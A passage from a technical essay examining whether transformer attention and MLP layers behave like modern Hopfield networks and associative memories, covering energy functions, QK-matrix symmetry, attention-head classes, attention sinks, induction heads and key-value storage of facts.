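A residual connection adds the retrieved average to the state instead of replacing the state with it. This removes the attractors, because nothing then corresponds to the quadratic term that keeps a Hopfield state from growing. In the earlier example with the patterns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, $\beta = 8$ and the query $(0.8, 0.6)$, ten of these additive updates lead to about $(10.6, 0.8)$. The direction is now close to the first pattern, but the state keeps growing and never settles. Ren and colleagues prove more generally that, without the quadratic term, an energy of this kind has local minima only at the edge of the allowed region, where the vectors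 reach their maximum length.

Normalisation supplies such an edge. If we rescale the state to length 1 after each update, the example goes through $(0.90, 0.43)$, $(0.97, 0.23)$ and $(0.99, 0.12)$ and converges to a point very close to the first pattern. It needs more steps than the Hopfield update because each step keeps part of the old state. Real transformers usually leave the stream unscaled and give each layer a normalised copy. The energy still falls or stays level, because adding $g$ to a vector turns it towards $g$, so the rescaled copy has a larger dot product with $g$ than before. The argument covers normalisation by root mean square, which Llama models use, once its learned scaling factors are folded into the weight matrices. The attractors are then directions in the stream, regardless of its length.

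Having many heads poses little problem for descent. If every head meets the matching condition, the sum of their writes is the gradient step for the sum of their energies. However, one head's energy can still rise while the total falls, and a minimum of the total can be a compromise that matches none of the heads' stored patterns. Finding that the total has settled therefore doesn't show that any particular head has retrieved a pattern.

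Rotary position encodings are a more serious problem. They rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position, so the QK matrix becomes $W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K$, where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. An ordinary head does not rotate its values, so its OV matrix is the same at every distance and cannot in general equal all of these QK matrices. The attention scores still have an energy, but the head's output no longer follows that energy's gradient exactly, even with tied weights. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by using ALiBi, which subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to distance and does not change the stored patterns.

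A head that takes only one step may stop short of an attractor, so Xu and colleagues tested whether repeating the step helps. Models trained to apply an ordinary attention block twice in a row did no better, and sometimes did worse. In layers with tied weights and a fixed context, a second step consistently helped, but three or more brought no consistent gain. An ordinary head's single step therefore doesn't seem to be the start of an unfinished retrieval.

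Each attention layer has a different energy function, so a step that lowers one layer's energy may raise the next layer's. Ren and colleagues point out that looped transformers, which apply the same weights repeatedly, fit the energy picture better.

The MLP layers need their own energy. Xu and colleagues show that a gated MLP layer, the type used in Llama models, takes a gradient step on such an energy if its output matrix is the transpose of its input matrix and the gate stays fixed during the step. They consider this energy's connection to associative memory unclear, and know of no capacity limits or convergence guarantees for it.

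Even if each kind of layer lowers its own energy, alternating between them need not lower the sum. Suppose one energy is $\frac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$ and the other is $\frac{1}{2}(x+1)^2$. Their sum is lowest at 0, but taking a full gradient step on each in turn moves the state back and forth between 1 and −1 forever. But *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yang, Huang and Wipf, 2022) proves that small alternating steps on well-behaved energies lower the sum as long as the state is far enough from the minimum. Closer to the minimum, the sum may fluctuate.

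### All tokens moving together

In a real transformer the context is not fixed. Every layer updates all the tokens at once, and each token serves as a key for others as well as a query. Yang and colleagues criticise the Hopfield identity on this point, since it describes a query that attends to a separate, fixed set of patterns. A joint energy for a layer without a causal mask would be

$$E(x_1,\dots,x_N) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i}\ln\sum_{j} e^{\beta\, x_i^T A x_j}$$

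Its negative gradient with respect to one token $x_m$ has two terms:

$$\sum_j p_{mj}\, A x_j \;+\; \sum_i p_{im}\, A^T x_i$$

Here $p_{mj}$ is the weight with which token $m$ attends to token $j$. The first term comes from $m$'s role as a query, and a head with $B = A$ supplies it. The second term, which standard attention lacks, comes from $m$'s role as a key. Every token that attends to $m$ also pulls $m$ towards a better match.

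No choice of weights can add the second term to a language model that predicts the next token. The term depends on the tokens that attend to a given token, which under a causal mask are that token and later ones. But the mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier positions, so it has no access to the later ones.

Suppose a single token attends only to itself, $A$ rotates vectors by 90 degrees, $B = A$, and the model rescales the token to length 1 after each layer. The token's score with itself is 0. The head adds a vector at right angles, which turns the token by 45 degrees and raises its score with the old key to 0.71, so the energy with a fixed context falls. But the next layer computes a new key from the turned token, and the score is 0 again. After eight layers the token is back where it started, although every layer lowered its own energy. The weight tying of Xu and colleagues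 therefore guarantees that each layer lowers its energy for a fixed context, but not that a single energy falls from layer to layer.

Matthias Bal (2021), in *Transformers Are Secretly Collectives of Spin Systems*, ran into a related obstacle in physics models of interacting spins. Because the strength of an attention connection depends on the inputs, differentiating the system's free energy produces an additional term. Bal called such input-dependent couplings "very weird and highly unusual", and in later work dropped the assumption that couplings are symmetric.

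A joint energy does exist for some simplified transformers without a causal mask. If $A$ is the identity, for instance, the two roles pull a token in the same directions. *YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026) uses the interaction energy $\sum_{i,j} e^{x_i\cdot x_j}$ and describes attention as a step along its gradient. *Sinkformers* (2021) proves that softmax attention is not a gradient flow (continuous movement along a gradient), and *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) attributes this to a lack of symmetry. Softmax divides each token's update by that token's own total, so two tokens no longer influence each other equally. Dividing by a positive number changes an update's length but not its direction, so in small enough steps the interaction energy still only rises or only falls. *YuriiFormer* is consistent with the *Sinkformers* proof because it measures distances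 differently for each token, which lets it treat the update as a gradient step. *Sinkformers* instead restores the symmetry by replacing softmax with a normalisation that makes both the rows and the columns of the attention matrix add up to one.

Even where a joint energy exists, tokens can follow it without retrieving a memory. In a model studied by Geshkovski and colleagues and summarised by Zimin and colleagues, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and the tokens' movement increases the interaction energy and gathers them into clusters. A Hopfield network can recover a pattern because the pattern stays fixed, but in this model the patterns are the tokens themselves, and they merge. Learned value matrices can pull tokens together, push them apart or do some of both, so a trained layer does not necessarily cluster them.

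Without symmetry, a system can also never settle. Poc-López and Aguilera (2024), in *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks*, treat attention as a Hopfield network with asymmetric connections. They simulated one attention layer that generates tokens from the last four, with weights and tokens limited to ±1. Depending on the output temperature, the sequence repeated itself, nearly repeated itself or became chaotic. Their model feeds its output back as new input, so it evolves as tokens are generated, and we can infer little from it about what happens from layer to layer. The simulations do show that attention can easily produce behaviour that no Hopfield-type energy allows.

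### How symmetric trained QK matrices are

In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured the symmetry of QK matrices in dozens of pretrained models. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which equals its own transpose, and a skew-symmetric part, which changes sign when transposed. The symmetry score is the squared size of the symmetric part minus that of the skew-symmetric part, divided by the squared size of the whole matrix. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for a skew-symmetric one, and close to 0 for a large random one.

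A second score, directionality, compares the total length of unusually long rows with that of unusually long columns, and is negative when the columns' total is larger. The table gives each model's median across layers. Encoders fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and decoders predict the next token.

| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | encoder | 0.72 | −0.07 |
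| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | decoder | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | decoder | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

A score of 0.51 means that the symmetric part makes up about three quarters of the matrix by squared size, and a score of 0 means it makes up half. The printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which conflicts with the stated range of −1 to 1. If the reported scores include that factor, the encoders' correct scores are half as large, but the order of the models stays the same.

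Encoders are generally more symmetric than decoders, though the groups overlap. ModernBERT, an encoder, has about the same symmetry score as the decoder Llama 2 13B and a slightly lower one than DistilGPT2, a decoder that scores 0.19. The directionality scores follow a less clear pattern. BERT-tiny, an encoder, has some of the most directional matrices, with a score of −0.79, and the results list Llama 3 8B twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

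Saponati and colleagues explain the difference by how training changes the QK matrix. When token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, training adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^T$ to the matrix. In an encoder, token $i$ can also help to predict token $j$, which adds a multiple of the transpose, and the sum of the two updates is roughly symmetric if the multiples are similar. In a decoder, the second update never happens because later tokens do not help to predict earlier ones. The paper also reports that starting encoders with symmetric matrices usually speeds up training. A 12-layer model reached its usual final loss 35% sooner on one dataset and 20% sooner on another, with no gain on a third. These matrices ended up more symmetric than those with a random start, but they lost some of their symmetry during training, so some asymmetry is evidently useful even in encoders.

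Symmetry matters only for the stronger claim. The derivation for a fixed context works for any matrix $A$, so the low symmetry scores of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B are not evidence against an energy for each head. The encoders' high scores indicate that they approximately satisfy one condition for a joint energy, but do not show that the OV matrices match. The scores also describe whole layers, so individual heads may be more or less symmetric than their layer. For models with rotary encodings, the product $W_Q^T W_K$ without the rotation gives only the score between a token and itself.

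### Whether heads write what they match

The weaker claim depends on agreement between the QK and OV matrices, and there seems to be no direct evidence of this. Saponati and colleagues measured only the QK matrices. The closest result comes from *VISIT* (2023), which translates a model's internal vectors into the words they promote most. The researchers expected the queries, keys and values to promote some of the same words, but found almost no overlap, even when they passed the queries and keys through the combined QK weights. This suggests that heads usually write something other than what they match. However, the paper notes that the method may fail on queries and keys, since they could use a different representation from the rest of the model. A better test would compute $g\cdot u$ for each head on real text and compare it with the value for random writes.

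Evidence about how energy changes across layers comes from models designed to have an energy function. Yang and colleagues built 12-layer transformers with symmetric weights and ran them on two datasets of movie reviews. The joint energy they had derived fell from layer to layer on average, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. For the trained models, they changed one term of the energy to stop the representations from collapsing. The results confirm that the theory works in models built to meet its main condition, even when they include nonlinear MLP layers, but do not show that an ordinary pretrained model lowers this energy or any other.

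Xu and colleagues instead forced the weights to match and measured how much performance the model lost. They trained small language models, most with 86 to 162 million parameters, and compared them with Llama-style baselines of the same dimensions trained on the same amount of text. Tying the attention weights halves the number of attention parameters but had only a small effect on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. With a second step per layer, tied attention could beat the baseline. Tied MLP layers did somewhat worse than ordinary ones. Models with both kinds of tied layer and two steps in each performed about as well as the baselines. They did slightly better in a test at 256 million parameters, where the tied model had two extra layers.

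The result suggests that small models can do without most of the freedom in the value and output matrices. But the second step requires extra computation and the tied models use ALiBi, both of which complicate the comparison. Xu and colleagues also add a learned diagonal matrix to $A$ and call it essential for good performance. It lets a head match and copy in every dimension of the stream, whereas an ordinary head works within a much smaller space. Most importantly, good performance with matched weights does not show that ordinary training produces them. If matched and unmatched heads perform equally well, there is little reason to expect training to favor the matched ones.

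Removing the value matrix hurts performance more than tying it. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024) reports that fixing the matrix to the identity can sharply reduce recall in small transformers when the context is short. Ren and colleagues also got worse results after removing it from one of their energy-based attention variants. These results are compatible with Xu and colleagues' findings, because their tied value matrix is still learned. A head apparently needs to learn what to write, but it can use the same weights for matching and writing.

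### What an approximate energy is still good for

Researchers who favour the optimisation view often do not claim that the whole model has a fixed energy. Zimin and colleagues explicitly do not regard transformers as consistently minimising or maximising one. They describe each attention or MLP layer as a gradient step modified by learned matrices, and use this description to design better architectures. When they added Nesterov momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent, their models predicted text better than a GPT-style baseline on two datasets. Ren and colleagues found that a Nesterov variant trained fastest of the designs they tried. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to other optimisers.

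These successes suggest that the view is useful for designing architectures, but they are little evidence of what trained weights do. A learned matrix can turn a gradient step in any direction, including uphill. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* treats attention as a step down the interaction energy $\sum_{i,j} e^{x_i\cdot x_j}$, while in the clustering results it is a step up the same energy. If the learned matrices allow steps in either direction, then calling a layer a modified gradient step predicts nothing about a particular trained model until someone measures its weights.

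The case for a per-head energy is stronger, because part of the Hopfield analysis never needed descent. The separation between keys limits how sharply a head can select one of them, whatever its OV matrix does. The sensitivity formula from the Hopfield analysis also carries over to real heads. If the context stays fixed and the query changes slightly, the head's average of values changes by that change multiplied by

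$$\beta\,\text{Cov}_p[v, k]$$

the covariance between values and keys under the attention weights. The formula holds for untied weights, rotary encodings and any number of layers, since it describes one head in one step. A head can therefore be very sensitive to its query when keys with different values compete for the weight. What the formula cannot tell us is whether later layers will shrink or amplify the change. In a Hopfield network the energy would settle that question, but in a trained transformer researchers have to perturb the activations and measure the result.

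## What does the comparison reveal about individual attention heads?

Ramsauer and colleagues used the Hopfield theory to sort the heads of trained models by how many tokens each one averages over. This gives a useful first overview of a model. But the sorting needs only the attention weights, and it can group a head that writes almost nothing with one that retrieves a single item precisely.

### Four classes of head

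For each query, Ramsauer and colleagues find the smallest number of tokens, $k$, whose attention weights add up to 0.90. A head's $k$ varies from text to text, so they take the median and compare it with $N$, the number of tokens in the input. The table shows the resulting classes and where each is common in the 12-layer BERT-base model.

| Class | Median $k$ | With 512 tokens | Hopfield interpretation | Common in |
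|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | above $N/2$ | more than 256 | average over nearly all patterns | first layer |
| II | $N/8$ to $N/2$ | 65 to 256 | large metastable state | layers 3 to 5 |
| III | $N/32$ to $N/8$ | 17 to 64 | medium metastable state | last layers |
| IV | up to $N/32$ | 16 or fewer | small metastable state or single pattern | layers 6 to 8 |

Ramsauer and colleagues suspect that class III heads collect the information needed for the task, and suggest them as the main target for improving transformers.

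Ramsauer and colleagues also followed a smaller BERT model through training. Around steps 9,000 to 10,000 of 1.45 million, many heads in the middle layers moved into class IV and the training loss had its second big drop. The researchers left open whether the shift was useful or a possibly harmful artefact. Heads in class IV then hardly changed for the rest of training. One possible reason is the derivative of the softmax. If a token has weight $p$, the derivative of that weight with respect to the token's own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token therefore gets a weak training signal about where to attend, whether or not it has found the right token.

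For the broad heads in the lower layers, Ramsauer and colleagues propose a cheaper replacement that ignores the content of the text. In a Gaussian averaging head, the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is proportional to

$$e^{-(s_j-\mu_i)^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $s_j$ is the place of position $j$ on a scale from −1 to 1, and the head rescales each position's weights so that they add up to one. The head learns only a centre $\mu_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$ for each position. With 512 positions, it has 1,024 parameters, compared with 98,304 in the query and key matrices of a BERT-base head. Ramsauer and colleagues do not report how well a model performs with these heads. A large $k$ does not by itself justify the replacement, because a head could spread its weight over 300 of 512 tokens, but over a different 300 in each text. It would be better to check first whether position alone predicts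 the head's weights.

### What the energy adds to the attention weights

Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is a more common measure than $k$ of how widely a head spreads its weight. An even spread over $m$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln m$ and a $k$ of about $0.9m$, so the two measures often agree. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used entropy in *What Does BERT Look At?* and found very broad heads in BERT's lower layers, which typically gave no single word more than 10% of their attention. They had essentially found the class I result a year earlier, without using Hopfield theory.

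Where the measures differ, $k$ can be less stable than entropy. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly over 511 others. If the main weight drops to 0.89, $k$ jumps from 1 to 48 and the head moves from class IV to class III, while its entropy only rises from 0.95 to 1.03. The classes also depend on the length of the text. In a prompt of 128,000 tokens, a head that averages 4,000 of them is in the same class, IV, as a head that copies from one token.

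The Hopfield names for the classes add the claim that repeated updates would settle in a state of the corresponding size. The weights after one step cannot confirm this, as the three-pattern example showed. Testing it would require running the Hopfield update on a head's actual query and keys until it settles, then counting the patterns that still carry weight.

The theory is more helpful in explaining why a head's entropy is high or low. Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, show that for a fixed query and fixed patterns

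$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\text{Var}_p(e)$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\text{Var}_p(e)$ is the variance of the similarities under the attention weights. Entropy therefore never rises as $\beta$ increases. For random patterns of length 1 it falls fastest when $\beta$ is around $\sqrt{d}$, and in a simulation with 16 patterns in 64 dimensions the transition lay between about 5 and 10. The 64-dimensional head from the earlier example, with its effective $\beta$ of 8, would be in the middle of this transition if its keys were random. Much lower entropy would indicate that its queries line up with particular keys. Alswaidan and Varner studied a method for generating new patterns from stored ones, so nobody should expect trained heads to match these figures closely.

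### Heads that park on the first token

In language models that predict the next token, many heads send most of their attention to the first token, which is usually a marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call this an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B give the first token an average weight of at least 0.3. In a typical prompt, the first token received almost 80% of the model's attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a lower share for a model with 15 billion parameters, 46.7% on average but 83% in one layer.

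A head that puts at least 0.90 of its weight on the first token has usually retrieved almost nothing, even though $k$ is 1, as it would be if the head had retrieved a single pattern. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head must assign weight to some token even when none is relevant. Attending to the first token barely changes the residual stream because that token's value vector is small. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, which has the largest value vector in their example, and otherwise attends to the first token, which has the smallest.

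The first token's key is also unusual. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that it is much shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as the queries. A sink may therefore not be an attractor. For example, with $\beta = 1$, a short sink key $(1, 0)$, two longer keys $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -3)$, and a query of $(10, 0)$, the first update gives the sink 99.99% of the weight and returns a state very close to $(1, 0)$. This state is so short that the second update gives the sink only 58%. Here the Hopfield reading of $k = 1$ as a fixed point near a single pattern would be wrong even for the keys.

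The energy does have a natural role in describing sinks. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head's output is roughly the average it would have produced from the other tokens, multiplied by the total weight on those tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore treats the sink as a gate, and writes the gate as a function of the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' scores. This log-sum-exp is the modern Hopfield energy without its quadratic term, apart from a factor of $-\beta$. With $p_0$ as the weight on the sink and $k_0$ as its key, the gate is

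$$1-p_0 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\beta q\cdot k_0\,+\,\beta E_{\text{rest}}(q)}}, \qquad E_{\text{rest}}(q) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{j\geq 1} e^{\beta q\cdot k_j}$$

When something in the text matches the query well, the energy over the remaining keys is low and the head writes more. We could derive this gating from the softmax without Hopfield networks, but the energy summarizes in a single number whether the context holds anything worth retrieving.

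Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help models by keeping repeated attention from mixing the tokens until they become too similar. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change affected the other tokens' representations much more without the marker at the start. This fits with evidence that many sink heads contribute little at a given moment. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the heads that attended most to the first token consistently had minimal impact. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of models that process images and text, which found that the sink holds structured, global information that shapes the output.

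BERT has a similar problem with its separator token. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to this token, and that from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to it barely affects the output. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, but for words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to the separator. Ramsauer and colleagues found many class IV heads in layers 6 to 8, so some of those heads may have been attending to the separator, with little effect on the output, rather than retrieving information, though neither study tests this.

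A fairer count would leave out the sink, rescale the remaining weights, and report the sink's share separately. Another option is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that this reduces the apparent attention to special tokens.

### When one averaging step is the best answer

Broad attention can also be what a task requires. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) describes single attention layers trained on three tasks for which the best possible answer can be calculated. Each prompt contained 500 clean vectors in 16 dimensions, drawn from a distribution that changed between prompts, and one more vector with random noise added. The model had to estimate that vector without the noise. The clean vectors lay in a flat subspace in the first task, on a sphere in the second, and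 in eight tight clusters in the third.

The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible clean vectors, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy vector $q$. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, a clean vector $x$ contributes in proportion to $e^{-\lVert x-q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. When all clean vectors have the same length, the distances differ only through the dot products, so the weight simplifies to $e^{x\cdot q/\sigma^2}$. Replacing the unknown distribution with the samples $x_t$ in the prompt gives

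$$\hat{x} = \sum_t x_t\,\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q/\sigma^2}}$$

This is one modern Hopfield update with $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$, so a noisier query requires more averaging. It also explains the weights that training should find. The QK matrix only needs to multiply by $1/\sigma^2$ because the plain dot product already measures the right similarity, and the OV matrix can leave the vectors unchanged because the samples are already the vectors to average.

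Models trained from random weights learned nearly scaled identity matrices in all three tasks, though the scales were not always the predicted ones. For the clusters, the QK scale was 5.1 instead of about 10, but many combinations of the two scales gave nearly the same error. The flat subspace needs a separate argument because its vectors vary in length. The best estimate there is a shrunken projection of the query onto the subspace, which attention without a softmax can compute. A softmax head approximated this projection with a low $\beta$ of about 0.19 and an output scale of about 1.6.

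Smart and colleagues prove that one step becomes optimal as the prompt grows, if the clean vectors all lie on a sphere around the origin. For clusters with some spread, one step is only approximately optimal. Further steps can make the estimate worse, because each one treats the previous estimate as a new observation with the original amount of noise. In an example on a circle, repeated updates moved the state to a distant minimum that no longer depended on the query. In the flat-subspace task, the version without a softmax shrinks the estimate by another third at each step, so it approaches zero.

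These heads meet the condition from the previous section that the QK and OV matrices match up to scale, so their single step lowers the energy. Training produced the match because the task is to produce a cleaned-up copy of the query. Smart and colleagues also cite Trockman and Kolter's observation that heads in trained transformers sometimes have weights resembling scaled identity matrices. Some heads in larger models might therefore work similarly, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they remove noise.

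### Averaging noisy examples or memorising one

In the previous experiment the stored vectors were clean, or nearly so. Alemanno (2026), in *Attention over noisy examples*, asks what happens when they are noisy too. The model has a set of hidden patterns, called archetypes, and stores only a few corrupted examples of each as its keys. It then receives a fresh corrupted example and performs one attention update, after which Alemanno takes the sign of each entry. The result depends on $\beta$:

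- At low $\beta$, examples of other archetypes drown out the right ones. This is crosstalk, the error that other stored patterns add to a retrieval because they overlap with the cue.
- At intermediate $\beta$, the update averages the examples of the right archetype and recovers a pattern that was never stored.
- At high $\beta$, it returns the single stored example closest to the query, including that example's errors.

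One simulation used 100 archetypes with 1,000 entries each and stored 16 examples per archetype. Each example agreed with its archetype on about 74% of the entries. The result matched the archetype on 96% of entries at the best $\beta$, but on only about 77% at very high $\beta$. If we rescale the patterns to length 1, the intermediate range runs from roughly $\beta = 13$ to $85$, with the best value near 19. The range widens in proportion to the square root of the number of entries.

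At this best value, only about half of the attention goes to examples of the right archetype. The other half does little harm because it is spread over 99 unrelated archetypes, whose contributions mostly cancel out. I calculated roughly from Alemanno's formulas that $k$ is about 950 of the 1,600 keys. The head that best recovers the archetype would therefore fall into class I, which Ramsauer and colleagues consider replacing with averages that ignore the input. Here that replacement would destroy the retrieval, which depends entirely on the extra attention to the 16 keys from the right archetype.

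Repeating the update mostly leads to memorisation, where the state settles on a stored example, unless the examples are numerous or accurate enough for their average to be stable. As in the denoising tasks, stopping after one step can give a better answer than continuing to an attractor.

Alemanno also trained a head of this form, with one adjustable key per example and an adjustable $\beta$, to reconstruct each stored example from a corrupted copy. The keys stayed close to the examples, but $\beta$ settled at 2.4 to 10 times the value that best recovers the archetypes. Setting $\beta$ by hand after training restored the performance almost completely, so the keys were suitable for recovering archetypes and only $\beta$ was too high. Training produced this higher $\beta$ because the task rewards returning the example itself. The training task used by Smart and colleagues did not reward returning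 a stored vector, since every prompt brought new vectors and the target was never among the stored ones.

The best $\beta$ also depends on the structure of the data. On two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, classification was most accurate when $\beta$ was more than twice the upper edge of the intermediate range. A class such as "shoe" contains several distinct groups, so averaging a few close examples works better than averaging the whole class. Alemanno did not test trained transformers, and the trained head's keys are weight memory, not context memory.

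### Matching one thing and retrieving another

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in small transformers, work quite differently from these denoising heads. They continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

This takes two heads in different layers. At each position, a head in an earlier layer copies information about the preceding token, so the residual stream at "Lovelace" also records that "Ada" came before it. The induction head uses this record as the key. At the second "Ada", its query matches keys that record "Ada" as the preceding token, so the head attends to "Lovelace". Its OV matrix then copies "Lovelace" to the current position.

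For this head, repeating the Hopfield update would only produce a cleaner version of the key, which represents "preceded by Ada", while the useful output, "Lovelace", comes from the value. This head would have a $k$ of 1, but so would a head that attends almost entirely to the first token and a head that copies an earlier "Ada". To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine which feature the QK matrix matches and what the OV matrix writes.

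Similar keys also affect an induction head differently from a Hopfield network. Suppose the text mentions both Ada Lovelace and the chemist Ada Yonath. The keys at the two surnames are nearly identical, since both record "Ada" as the preceding token. A Hopfield network that averages these keys returns a pattern close to each of them, but the induction head averages the values at those positions and so promotes both surnames.

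## Does the comparison help find where a model stores facts?

The equivalence between attention and the modern Hopfield network doesn't show where a model stores facts learned in training, because the network's stored patterns come from the current prompt. The equivalence also holds for any parameters, including random ones, so it doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

Two other associative-memory models do describe the parameters. One treats each neuron in an MLP layer as a stored key with a value attached, and the other treats a whole weight matrix as the sum of many key-value pairs. They explain well how many facts a transformer can hold, but they allow those facts to be stored in several places, so researchers have had to run experiments to find which places a trained transformer uses.

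### MLP neurons as keys and values

Geva and colleagues write an MLP layer, without its biases, as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(k_i\cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one position and $m$ is the number of neurons. Neuron $i$ compares the stream with its key $k_i$ and writes its value $v_i$ in proportion to the result. The activation function $f$ is often ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If $f$ were a softmax over all the neurons, the layer would perform the same kind of lookup as attention, but with fixed parameters as keys and values.

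The layer becomes a dense associative memory if every neuron writes the same vector that it reads, so that $v_i = k_i$. The two-group network of Krotov and Hopfield then has the energy

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{2}\,x\cdot x - \sum_{i=1}^{m} F(k_i\cdot x), \qquad F' = f$$

and a gradient step of size 1 replaces $x$ with $\text{MLP}(x)$. Even this tied layer is a weak memory when $f$ is ReLU. $F(z)$ is then $\frac{1}{2}z^2$ for positive $z$, which is no steeper than the 1982 energy. Doubling the length of $x$ also quadruples the energy, so no state other than zero can be an isolated minimum. The layer would need biases or normalisation to have useful attractors.

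Ordinary transformers do not tie these weights. With ReLU, an untied layer has an energy only if each value is a multiple of its own key. The reason is that a neuron adds the matrix $v_i k_i^T$ to the layer's derivative when it switches on. The derivative of a gradient is always symmetric, but this matrix is symmetric only if the two vectors are parallel. (The argument assumes that no two neurons switch on at exactly the same boundary.)

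Untying the weights therefore means the layer loses its energy function, and with it the attractors and the guarantee that repeated updates settle. The layer still works as a lookup that matches a cue and adds up the associated values. This is better for storing facts, because a neuron that responds to "Poland" can now write "Warsaw" instead of only more of "Poland". In the terms of Millidge and colleagues, the tied layer is autoassociative and the untied one is heteroassociative.

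Geva and colleagues tested the key-value reading on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and an expert looked for patterns in them. The expert found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as texts ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows.

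The values fit the theory less well. The researchers took the passage that most activates each key and checked whether its next word is the one that the matching value promotes most. The two words almost never agreed in the first ten layers, but from layer 11 the rate of agreement rose to 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it still means few neurons directly link a text to its next word.

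Retrieval also involved many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any of its neurons. A researcher who looks for a single neuron that holds a fact will therefore often fail to find one.

Being able to write a layer as a key-value memory is also only weak evidence that it stores facts. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, including the matrices inside attention heads, can be written this way, with the training examples as keys.

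### Weight matrices as sums of pairs

A linear associative memory stores pairs of keys and values in one matrix:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^T$$

Each term $v_i k_i^T$, called an outer product, returns $v_i$ multiplied by the dot product of $k_i$ with the cue. If the keys have length 1, cueing the memory with $k_j$ gives

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i\neq j} (k_i\cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The sum on the right is the crosstalk. For example, if the keys for Poland and Portugal have a dot product of 0.3, the cue "Poland" returns Warsaw plus 0.3 times Lisbon. Perpendicular keys produce no crosstalk, but $d$ dimensions allow only $d$ of them. With more keys, one can choose the matrix that minimises the error, a method that *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) traces to Kohonen.

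This model and the previous one use the word "key" differently. For Geva and colleagues, a key is the weights one neuron uses to read from the stream. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it is the pattern of activations that an input produces across the neurons. When an MLP layer's output matrix is described as a linear associative memory, "key" has the second meaning, so each fact is spread over many neurons.

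We have good reason to expect trained matrices to look like this. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) prove that gradient descent produces a weighted sum of outer products if the vectors for the input and output tokens stay fixed. The random starting matrix remains as an extra term, but has little effect on the readout in high dimensions. They also trained a two-layer transformer on sequences based on Shakespeare's text. One of its matrices had to learn which character usually follows which. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives the ideal version of that matrix, in which each pair of characters is weighted by the logarithm of the probability that the second follows the first.

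How many pairs fit depends on what counts as success. Random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have dot products of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the crosstalk has a length of about $\sqrt{N/d}$ and becomes larger than the stored value once $N$ exceeds $d$. But a language model only needs the right token to score higher than the others, which doesn't require reproducing the value exactly. Crosstalk changes each token's score by only about $\sqrt{N}/d$, because most of it points in directions unrelated to that token.

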